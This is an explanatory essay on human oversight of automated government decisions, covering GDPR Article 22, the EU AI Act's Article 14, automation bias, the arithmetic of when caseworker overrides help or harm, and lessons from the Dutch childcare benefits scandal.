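Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Under the first two exceptions, people still have the right to obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. For decisions authorised by law, which include most benefit decisions, the article requires only "suitable measures" to protect the person and leaves much of the choice of measures to the legislature.

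The word "solely" gives authorities a reason to add an official who does very little. For example, according to *Automation of Processes in Public Administration in Selected Member States* (Jančát, 2025), Austrian courts do not allow purely automated decisions without a special law, because the responsible authority must have decisive influence over the process. But they accept a computer-produced decision if an authorised person approves sending it.

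European data-protection authorities set a higher standard in guidance from 2018. They said the person must do more than make a token gesture, must consider all the relevant data, and must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The case began after a lender refused a German woman a loan and she asked SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company, how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. Without this ruling, the scoring company could say that it had decided nothing, while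 the lender might be unable to explain the score.

The case concerned private credit, but its reasoning should worry a public body whose officials almost always follow a score. Polish job-centre counsellors, for example, changed fewer than 1% of the profiles their software produced. The ruling may also encourage a council to cite frequent overrides as evidence that its officials do not rely heavily on a score, even if many of those overrides were harmful.

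The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrites Article 22 for UK law. A decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement in particular kinds of cases. Organisations may generally make solely automated decisions if they provide safeguards, but stricter rules apply when the decisions involve sensitive data such as health records. The safeguards require them to tell the person about the decision, let her comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if she wants it. Mrs Carter's council would face the stricter rules if its software used her medical records.

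Several Australian statutes allow computers to make decisions on an official's behalf, and a 2024 amendment to the Privacy Act adds a duty of disclosure from 10 December 2026. Organisations covered by the Act, including federal agencies, will have to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that software makes with personal information. This includes decisions where a person has the final say but software contributes substantially and directly. The duty does not give people a right to have a person decide. The royal commission on Robodebt had recommended broader reform in 2023, and the government consulted on a general legal framework in late 2024.

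### What the AI Act asks for, and when

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the design of the software as well as the official's role. Article 14 applies to systems that the Act calls high-risk. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must build it so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes understanding its limits, interpreting its output and deciding in any particular situation to disregard, override or reverse that output. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must give them support. *Algorithmic Administration and the EU AI Act* (Kastanas and Pavlidis, 2025) argues that oversight must be more than a formality, so overseers also need adequate documentation.

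The high-risk uses listed in the European Commission's *AI Act* include sorting CVs, scoring exams and some decisions about access to public services. But the Act's definition of AI leaves out software that only carries out rules people have written. The council's one-line test of whether a score reaches 60 would fall outside it, and Robodebt's division of a yearly income by 26 probably would too. Kastanas and Pavlidis also point out that if a system is not formally high-risk, the Act's duties for high-risk systems do not automatically apply when an authority uses it in a way that seriously affects people's rights.

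Article 14 does not yet bind suppliers of benefits or recruitment software, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of the high-risk duties. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before those duties would have begun, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The current timetable below comes from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026.

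| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the original bans, including social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models, governance and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans added by the Omnibus, and marking of AI-generated content by some older systems |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses such as recruitment, education and public benefits |
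| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI built into regulated products |

One reason for the delay was that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards that companies need. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Until December 2027, a rejected job applicant in the EU who wants a person to reconsider her case must rely mainly on the GDPR and national law.

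### Can people do what these laws expect?

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 documents, including 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of policy guidance and ten documents about two disputed kinds of American risk assessment. Some restricted decisions made solely by software, some emphasised the official's discretion, and others required meaningful human input. The documents rarely cited evidence that these measures work.

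Green argues that most research finds people unable to oversee algorithms reliably in any of these ways. If so, laws that require oversight make matters worse, because they let an authority use a faulty system that it could not have justified without the official. If the system later harms somebody, the authority and its supplier can say that the official made the final decision. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that takes the force of a crash to protect the rest.

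Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm before using it, rather than simply remove the official and keep the software. An agency should first explain in writing why it needs an algorithm for the decision, with evidence that the proposed oversight works and that the algorithm improves officials' decisions. The public should then be able to review this justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only after democratic approval.

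Studies of overrides support much of Green's argument, but they suggest that whether overrides help depends on the task. Allegheny County's hotline workers seemed to correct many scores that rested on missing records, while most bail judges made an algorithm's predictions worse by overriding them. A law that requires only "meaningful" human involvement does not distinguish between these tasks.

Another reply is that an official may be worth having even if she does not make decisions more accurate. Ana Maria Corrêa, Sara Garsia and Abdullah Elbi give three reasons for oversight in their 2025 article on the AI Act, *Better Together?* (unrelated to the child-protection trial of the same name). Oversight may correct bias and error, it provides a person who can answer for the decision, and it allows for empathy with someone's circumstances. Their example of empathy is a teacher who talks to a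 failing student and learns of a learning disability or trouble at home. But they think the Act only partly supports these aims, for instance because it contains too little detail on how organisations should arrange oversight.

Responsibility is the weakest of these reasons if the official has no real power, because she then answers for somebody else's decision. Finland deals with this more directly. Its constitution makes officials personally liable for their acts in office, and the parliamentary ombudsman objected when the tax authority assigned all liability for automated decisions to "process owners". Authorities must now record who prepares, approves and checks each automated process. Public-sector employees who do this work without being civil servants have similar criminal liability to those who are. These rules make it harder to blame a caseworker for a threshold somebody else mistyped.

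Under Green's proposal, an agency that cannot prove that an algorithm and its overseer work well together goes on using officials alone, even though nobody has asked for similar proof about those officials. American asylum judges, for example, have differed widely on similar claims without any algorithm. It would be fairer to compare the proposed system with the officials it would replace, and to require evidence about both.

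### Warning people about their own bias

Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision in EU law to name a cognitive bias. Article 14 names no other bias, although overseers may also reject good advice because they distrust software.

Laux and Ruschemeier think the Act gives this duty to the wrong party, or at least should not give it to the provider alone. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls workload, training and working conditions, which also affect automation bias. A provider might just add a warning notice, and the caseworker would still have 40 files to clear by evening. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the law should require measures that make the bias less likely, and that the technical standards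 should refer to current research.

The duty would also be hard to enforce. To prove automation bias, a regulator would have to show that an official accepted a wrong output because it came from software. One decision cannot establish a pattern, and for many decisions nobody knows the right answer. Providers may also protect themselves by encouraging officials to doubt the output. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that officials who correct the output too often may wrongly deprive people of something they have a right to.

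The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, examined organisations' mistaken assumptions about oversight in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). It cites a paradox that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: an organisation automates a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that the machine is doing it well.

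According to the EDPS, organisations also assume that an official with formal authority will feel free to use it. In Poland, some local managers discouraged job-centre staff from changing profiles, or forbade it, because they feared scrutiny from above. Under Robodebt, targets for the number of debt notices discouraged employees from reviewing them properly. Training officials to recognise automation bias would have done little to solve either problem.

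Explanations can mislead even when they are easy to understand. EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients. They chose less accurately when they saw a wrong recommendation with a simple explanation. This matters for the AI Act, which expects officials to oversee a system partly by understanding its output.

EDPS, drawing on research by Sarah Sterz and colleagues, lists what an overseer needs: a way to intervene, the relevant information, real freedom to override, and intentions that fit the role. It adds enough time and decent working conditions. Where officials rely heavily on a system's recommendations, it recommends that the organisation treat the system as if it were deciding alone. These conditions are more useful than the word "meaningful" because an auditor could check most of them. Intentions are harder to check, and an official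 who sincerely wants to help the person in front of her may still be unfair to somebody else.

### A caseworker in the register

Some governments publish registers of the algorithms they use, which could show whether an official has a real role in the decision. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines one entry in the register of an unnamed Dutch city. The entry describes Avola, a coded-rule system that applies the law on welfare eligibility. According to the entry, Avola only supports caseworkers, who make the final decision.

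The researchers worked with eight people from the city administration, the municipal ombudsman's office and civil-society organisations. A legal adviser among them noted that the entry could not show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. They might be short of time, or reluctant to depart from Avola's recommendation because quality-control staff check whether departures are justified. A caseworker who agreed with a wrong recommendation might attract less attention.

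The register also recorded that the city had assessed Avola's effects on data protection and fundamental rights, but the entry for each assessment was only "yes". The city let the researchers read the fundamental-rights assessment. City staff had answered a question about how the city measured errors by writing that errors happened but were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". The assessment mentioned legal tests before the system went into use but did not specify them.

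The researchers found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's rights, and the failures they describe are possibilities, not recorded cases. Avola may work well and its caseworkers may read every file, but an outsider couldn't tell from the register or the assessment whether they do or whether they accept every recommendation without reading the files. To show this, the city would have to publish how often caseworkers disagree with Avola and how often they turn out to be right when they do.

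Complaints might reveal mistakes, but the city sends each one to the caseworker responsible for the case. De Troya and colleagues warn that staff may then settle complaints one at a time and never notice that several have the same cause.

### The applicant who is not in the room

Laws on human involvement mostly protect the person whose case the official is considering. They give little guidance on when an override is unfair to other applicants.

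Suppose Mrs Carter asks for human intervention and an official awards her the grant. The council has then met its duty under Article 22. Another woman with 58 points and the same seizures may never learn that she could ask, and the article does not require anyone to look for her. A safeguard that depends on a request also favours people who know their rights and can argue their case well, an inequality that fixed rules should reduce.

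In recruitment, an override can directly deprive someone else of a job. Article 14 of the AI Act requires software to let a recruiter pass over the second-ranked candidate for the ninth, but it does not define a good reason for doing so. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on a high-risk system's output. The second-ranked candidate may struggle to use that right, because she lost the job when the recruiter ignored the output.

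Some national rules do take other people's interests into account. Hungary allows automatic decisions only where no party has an opposing interest. But a person further down a waiting list is not usually a party to the case ahead of her. When the Finnish government proposed its law, it argued that coded rules can promote equality by treating similar cases alike. Finnish authorities must therefore document how they ensured that their automated rules do not discriminate unlawfully.

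Older law fills part of the gap. Discrimination law applies to an official's override as much as to any other decision, and so do the English and German duties to keep to published policies and settled practices. But an applicant who was treated worse than others can seldom use these protections without finding out how the authority treated those other applicants. If officials at the council corrected one wrongly refused application and left Mr Brook's alone, neither Article 14 nor Article 22 would require them to compare the two.

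## When should overrides be allowed, and how can they be kept even-handed?

European law often requires that officials be able to override software, but it mostly leaves public bodies to decide when they should. A council that lets caseworkers depart from the home-help score has to decide which reasons justify doing so, and then make sure caseworkers apply them consistently.

### The professor with the broken leg

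The American psychologist Paul Meehl described the clearest case for an override in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Suppose an equation uses a professor's age, subject and personality to predict a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. If his doctor then mentions that he has just broken his leg, no sensible person would stick with that prediction.

The broken leg justifies an override because it almost settles the question, anyone can check it, and the equation doesn't include it. A feeling that the professor looked tired this morning is a much weaker reason. Tiredness might matter a little, but an official would have to guess how much, and a colleague might not have noticed it.

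Meehl also quoted the psychologist Gordon Allport, who objected to inferring that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending because 80% of such delinquents reoffend. Allport was right that each delinquent has a history the percentage leaves out, but if that were enough to set the percentage aside, every case would be an exception. In a 1989 article in *Science*, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions and overturn more correct conclusions than incorrect ones.

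### How accurate overrides have to be

For decisions with only two outcomes, such as paying or refusing a grant, simple arithmetic gives the point at which overrides start to do harm. Let *e* be the share of the software's outputs that are wrong, *h* the share of those wrong outputs that officials override, and *f* the share of right outputs that they override. The errors that remain are the wrong outputs nobody changed and the right outputs somebody did:

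error after overrides = *e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Overrides reduce errors only if *eh* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*, which means that corrective overrides outnumber harmful ones.

Suppose the software gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, and officials correct half of those errors. If they also override 5% of the 900 right outputs, they correct 50 errors and add 45, so the error rate falls from 10% to 9.5%. If they override 6% of the right outputs, they add 54 errors, and the error rate rises to 10.4%. The office would then make fewer errors with no overrides at all, even though its officials correct half of the software's mistakes and leave 94% of its right outputs alone.

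Officials have to be more careful about overriding software when it is more accurate. If the software is wrong 30% of the time and officials catch half of its mistakes, they can wrongly override up to 21% of its correct outputs before they add more errors than they fix. If it is wrong 2% of the time and they still catch half of its mistakes, that limit falls to about 1%.

Overrides also make decisions less consistent. Software alone would give an applicant the same answer whichever official handled the case. Suppose one official wrongly overrides 2% of the software's correct outputs and another wrongly overrides 10%. If their mistakes are unrelated, exactly one of them would override a correct output in 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.10 = 11.6% of those cases, so the applicant's result would depend on which official handled the case. If the second official made all of the first's mistakes as well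 as others, the figure would be 8%.

If both officials catch half of the wrong outputs, the first has an error rate of 6.8% and the second has one of 14%, so an applicant is about twice as likely to get a wrong decision from the second. A manager who looked only at their average, 10.4%, would not notice the difference.

### Three applicants for home help

The council has to decide what counts as a wrong output before it can use this arithmetic. If the right output is whatever the published rule gives, software that compares a score with 60 should hardly ever be wrong, and almost every override will be harmful. If the right output is the one that serves the rule's purpose, refusing Mrs Carter was an error. Suppose 20 in every 1,000 applicants are in a position like hers. If caseworkers find ten of them, they must make fewer than ten harmful overrides among the other 980 to reduce the total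 number of errors.

Mrs Carter's seizures are much like the broken leg. A doctor can confirm them, and they show directly that she needs help, but the form leaves them out. A caseworker should be able to take them into account, unless the council has already considered illnesses that come and go and decided not to count them. A hunch that Mrs Allen will soon recover is more like the professor's tired face, and nobody should be able to cancel her grant because of it.

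Correcting Mr Brook's refusal takes no judgement at all, only a comparison of 62 with 60.

A caseworker who simply thinks the threshold is too high should raise it with the people who set it, not make exceptions.

### A few changes can undo a policy

Capping overrides to limit the damage from bad ones, for instance at 1% of cases, may not protect a council's policy. In *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024) distinguish the policy-maker, who chooses the software and the social goals it should serve, from the reviewer, who makes the final decision about each person. They prove that a policy-maker who ignores what the reviewer will do can choose the wrong software, even when the reviewer may change only a limited share of outputs.

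For example, if 1,000 people apply for home help, a 1% cap on overrides allows ten. If only 20 of the applicants belong to a particular ethnic minority, those ten overrides could reverse the results for half of them.

Tschiatschek and colleagues tested the idea on 506 records from a well-known Boston housing dataset. They trained a model to predict whether homes in a district were worth more than the median, and penalised it if its decisions were related to the proportion of Black residents or to the property-tax rate. The penalty weights, 0.5 and 0.25, represented the policy-maker's priorities. The researchers then found a wide range of other weights that would have changed at most 1% of the decisions, or about five records. A reviewer who could change only five decisions could therefore put noticeably different priorities into effect. On a milder reading, if such different priorities lead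 to almost the same decisions, it may not matter much which of them the reviewer holds.

In another test, the researchers split the records into two groups by the proportion of Black residents, as though each group had its own local reviewer. They tried different ways of deciding on records the model had not seen, with higher imbalance counting as worse.

| How the decisions were made | Imbalance by proportion of Black residents | Imbalance by tax rate | Accuracy |
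|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone, with the policy-maker's goals | 6.65 | 3.40 | 45% |
| Local reviewers corrected some decisions to match the recorded answers | 7.99 | 3.56 | 55% |
| Local reviewers pursued the policy-maker's goals within their own group | 5.94 | 3.88 | 48% |

The reviewers who corrected decisions became more accurate, but their decisions tracked race more closely. Those who shared the policy-maker's goals improved one measure and worsened the other, because each saw only part of the population. However, the differences in imbalance are small compared with their margins of error, and an accuracy of 45% is worse than tossing a coin when about half the answers are yes. The test illustrates how such a conflict can arise, but it does not measure how often this happens in a benefits office.

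Tschiatschek and colleagues recommend setting clear limits on what reviewers may change and looking carefully at the reasons of anyone who often departs from the software. They also recommend showing reviewers the office's overall figures while they work, which would help with goals that nobody can judge from a single file. Mrs Carter's caseworker, for example, cannot tell from one form whether the council is refusing women more often than men.

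### Reasons, second opinions and monitoring

A council can choose among several ways to keep overrides even-handed, and most of them improve one quantity at the expense of another.

| Measure | Wrong outputs caught (*h*) | Right outputs spoiled (*f*) | Differences between officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published grounds for exceptions | Fewer, if the list omits a good reason | Fewer | Smaller |
| Written reasons | Perhaps fewer | Fewer | Smaller, if somebody compares the reasons |
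| Second review before an override | Fewer | Far fewer | Smaller |
| Overrides only in the applicant's favour | No mistaken awards caught | No correct awards spoiled | None for people the software approves |
| Monitoring by official and by group | More, if officials learn from the results | Fewer | Smaller |
| Amending the rule after repeated exceptions | Fewer wrong outputs to catch (*e* falls) | Fewer occasions for mistakes | Smaller |
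| Appeal | More, among people who appeal | Reverses some harmful overrides | Larger between those who appeal and those who don't |

Most of these entries are predictions, because very little research has compared the measures. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) write in *Rethinking the Loop*, a report on American public benefits, that existing research does not clearly show which kinds of oversight suit benefits decisions. They ask agencies to give staff the time, training and real power to overturn an output, and to monitor whether this works.

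Requiring written reasons for overrides should discourage staff from acting on hunches, and it gives colleagues a record to compare with similar cases. Like the supervisor's approval that Allegheny County required, it may also discourage overrides that would correct mistakes, since a caseworker who accepts the software's output usually has nothing to explain. A council could make the burden more equal by also asking for reasons for a random sample of accepted outputs.

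Requiring two officials to agree on an override can leave more of the software's mistakes uncorrected. If the software is wrong 10% of the time and each official would independently catch half of its mistakes, software errors would remain in 5% of decisions when one official can override alone, and in 7.5% when two must agree.

| Right outputs each official would wrongly override | Errors with one official | Errors if two must agree |
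|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.8% | 7.5% |
| 6% | 10.4% | 7.8% |
| 10% | 14.0% | 8.4% |

Requiring a second official to agree to an override improves decisions in the careless offices but makes them slightly worse in the careful one, because two officials who must agree catch only a quarter of the software's mistakes. Australia's planned escalation route for aged care also requires two people to agree, an assessor and a delegate, so it may miss mistakes in the same way. But real reviewers are seldom independent, and adding a second one changes little if that person can see what the first decided and usually goes along with it.

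Allowing overrides only in the applicant's favour would fully protect Mrs Allen. This rule is easiest to defend if wrongly refusing a grant does more harm than wrongly paying one. If it does three times as much harm, turning refusals into awards is worthwhile when more than one in four of those overrides corrects a mistake, while cancelling awards is worthwhile only when more than three in four do. The council still has to pay for the mistaken awards, and if its budget is fixed, somebody else goes without. The rule fails for jobs and school places, because favouring one applicant takes the place from another.

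Counting how often each official overrides the software is easy but can mislead. The bail judges who improved on the algorithm overrode it about as often as those who did worse. To check whether overrides are right, the council could have experienced colleagues re-read a random sample of files without seeing the software's output or the first decision. Re-reading only overridden files would be enough to show whether corrective overrides outnumber harmful ones. To learn how many of the software's mistakes caseworkers miss, the council would also have to sample the outputs they accepted. Each file needs more than one reader, because readers may disagree.

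Small numbers limit what monitoring can prove about one caseworker. A caseworker who sees 200 correct outputs a year and wrongly overrides 5% of them will average ten harmful overrides a year, but by chance the count could range from about 4 to 16. A year's figures might distinguish her from a colleague who wrongly overrides 20%, but not from one who wrongly overrides 6%. Comparisons between groups of applicants can combine many caseworkers' decisions, so they may reveal a pattern sooner.

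### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Netherlands came close to forbidding exceptions in its childcare benefits system, and the result was disastrous. A ban would therefore be a risky way for the council to avoid these problems.

The Dutch tax authority paid parents an advance towards childcare costs and could check those costs afterwards. Parents who could not prove that they had paid the full cost had to return the whole advance, which a parliamentary inquiry called the "all or nothing" approach. Suppose a year's childcare cost €12,000, the authority advanced €10,000, and the parents could prove that they had paid all but €600. A proportionate rule would take back €500, because the parents had proved 95% of the cost, but under the Dutch approach they would owe the full €10,000.

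Mistakes in paperwork could have the same effect. The inquiry's report, the House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), describes a series of judgments by the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes. In 2011 the court held that a parent had no right to any benefit because her preliminary agreement with a childminder left out the hourly price, the number of hours and the duration, and so did not count. In 2013, when a parent argued that repayment had caused her serious financial hardship, the court replied that the authority had no power to excuse her from repaying.

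Under the statute, a person who had to repay owed the full amount, and there was no hardship clause. But some of the severity came from the way officials and judges read the law. The inquiry committee concluded that the courts had for years helped to apply it more ruthlessly than it required. In October 2019 the Council of State reversed its position, relying on Dutch authorities' general duty to act proportionately, which had been law all along. Bert Marseille, a professor of public administration at the University of Groningen, said the tax office had never been legally obliged to demand €10,000 from someone who could not justify €10 (quoted in DutchNews.nl, 2021).

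Officials also wrongly treated many parents as fraudsters, so the affair doesn't show the effect of strict rules alone. In what the inquiry calls the "80/20" approach, they accepted the risk of pursuing law-abiding parents along with guilty ones. The authority denied affordable payment plans to parents it accused of malice or gross negligence. A fair investigation might have spared many of them. But it would not have helped an honest parent who had lost a receipt, because the all-or-nothing rule also applied to honest mistakes.

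An official with the power to make exceptions could have helped such parents, and might also have alerted the government to the fault in the rule. Officials at the social affairs ministry warned in August 2013 that full repayment was a harsh penalty for uninformed parents, but the approach lasted another six years.

In 2020 the government expected the repair work to take about two years and set aside €500 million. By October 2026 the budget was approaching €12 billion and the responsible minister hoped to finish by the end of 2027, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. The government had meanwhile made the compensation more generous by moving everyone covered by the hardship scheme to a better one in December 2020, according to Herstel Toeslagen's *Hardship scheme*, an official guide for parents. The bill may grow again because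 a court in The Hague held the state liable in November 2026 for harm to the children of one affected parent. The ruling prompted questions in parliament from van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

### Exceptions written as rules

The government responded in 2020 with a bill that added a duty to weigh people's interests and a general hardship clause. The explanatory memorandum, the Tweede Kamer's *Wijziging van de Algemene wet inkomensafhankelijke regelingen* (2020), describes an unusual way to make exceptions without leaving them to individual caseworkers. The benefits office sends a hardship request to the finance ministry, which asks whether the law has caused a seriously unfair result that the legislature did not foresee and would have prevented. If it has, the ministry writes a policy rule for that kind of case and normally publishes it.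 The benefits office then applies the rule to the person who asked and to others in the same position. The ministry also tells the departments that can amend the law what it has learned.

This reduces the differences between officials and can lower the system's error rate for everyone. It would suit the home-help council, because Mrs Carter's caseworker would not have to decide alone how much weight to give her seizures, and the next applicant with seizures would get the same treatment. But it is slow for someone who needs help this week. A person also cannot appeal against the ministry's refusal to write a new rule, only against the benefit decision.

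The compensation scheme for past cases also needed a threshold. An advisory committee had proposed reopening old decisions only where at least €10,000 a year was at stake. The government chose €1,500, because a smaller sum can hurt a poor family just as badly. Any threshold excludes people just below it, so a scheme for correcting strict rules will also produce some hard cases.

Dutch hardship clauses also do not let officials set aside limits that the legislature chose deliberately. De Brauw Blackstone Westbroek's *Beoordeling toepassing hardheidsclausule Awir* (2023), a law firm's advice to parliament, gives the example of a widow who had to repay a whole year's housing benefit because her savings on 1 January 2019 were €1,984 over the limit. She had expected to pay €3,240 for her husband's gravestone in 2018, but a delay she could not control moved the work to 2019.

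The state secretary refused to make an exception under the savings-test part of the clause because the legislature had deliberately chosen a fixed date for measuring savings. The lawyers thought the refusal reasonable. An exception would have needed a new category in the regulations, which other people could then have used. The lawyers advised members of parliament who disliked the result to debate the law and, if necessary, change it.

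The gravestone resembles the broken-leg example in that an official could check the bill and it accounted for the whole excess. But any fixed date will fall just before a large payment for some people, and the legislature had accepted this to keep the rule simple. An official who made an exception for a gravestone would soon have to decide about a delayed roof repair. The strongest argument for the widow is that losing a year's benefit was a severe penalty for exceeding the limit by €1,984. A rule that reduced the benefit gradually as savings rose would have helped both her and the owner of the leaking roof.

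When the same hardship keeps recurring, officials can publish the ground for an exception in advance. A Dutch policy decree in Staatscourant (2024), the official gazette, covers people who met all the substantive conditions but lost a large amount of benefit because of a small formal defect, such as a missing signature. It does not protect those who ignored repeated requests to fix the defect. Officials still have to judge what counts as small, but two of them are much more likely to agree about a missing signature than about what is "unreasonably harsh".

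A power to make exceptions does little if officials don't use it. *Evaluatie toeslagenstelsel* (Kok, Heil and colleagues, 2022), an evaluation for the finance ministry, found that the authority had made little use of its power to reduce repayments up to the end of 2021. More than half of the people surveyed felt that the authority did not take their personal situation into account. In 2025 the government was still trying to allow more leniency. The social affairs minister planned to cut penalties and let benefits agencies forgive honest mistakes, according to *Van Hijum proposes law ending sanctions for "honest mistakes"* (DutchNews.nl, 2025).

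Appeals could not correct bad first decisions during the affair, because the judges accepted the authority's reading of the law. They have also been slow since then. By early September 2024, parents had lodged about 12,000 objections to decisions in the repair operation, and the agency had settled only 3,600, according to Universiteit Leiden's *Outcry over unorthodox measures* (2024). The agency proposed paying the remaining parents €5,000 each, which angered parents, lawyers and academics. Paying them all the same sum would have treated strong and weak objections alike, without deciding whether any of them was right.

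### People who know how to ask

Exceptions may help the wrong people, because applicants who know their rights and argue well are more likely to be granted an exception. On this view, a strict rule is fairer.

The Dutch evaluation gives this objection some support. Benefits can depend on a couple's income for the whole year, so people who separate may have to repay money because a former partner earned more after they split up. An exception existed until 2012, when the government dropped it because it was complicated and fewer than 100 people a year used it. The government restored it in 2018, and by 2021 it covered nearly 2,000 cases a year, but few people have heard of it. The evaluation's survey also found that people who were better at getting things done, and who had more support from family and friends, generally had better experiences with benefits, while people under financial stress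 had worse experiences.

But strict rules also favour capable people. Under the all-or-nothing approach, a parent with organised receipts kept €10,000 that a disorganised parent with the same childcare costs had to repay. Abolishing exceptions would only have increased the advantage of being organised. A rule can treat people equally regardless of such skills only if it is simple to satisfy, and rules that require a 43-page visa form or an 80-screen benefits application are not simple.

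The office would do better to look for the people who did not ask. After granting Mrs Carter's request, the council could add a question to the form about needs that vary from day to day, and reopen recent refusals of applicants who scored 55 to 59 points. Caseworkers could also telephone a random sample of refused applicants each month and ask what the form had missed. These calls would uncover problems that nobody had complained about, and reach people however well they write letters.

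This work takes time, as the Dutch repair operation shows. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that victims who want further compensation can list their losses on a government website or tell their story to a foundation, which then works out a sum. Both routes follow the same principles. The website can produce an offer in a month, while the foundation takes three times as long and has waiting lists in some regions. Four out of five victims still choose the foundation. In September 2026 the foundation was finishing about 300 cases a month but needed to finish at least 675 to meet the government's deadline.

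Many people evidently want somebody to listen to them, even when a form would be faster. But every long conversation lengthens the wait for the next person. If the council added a question to the form for each repeated exception, its caseworkers would have more time for applicants whose problems the form doesn't cover.
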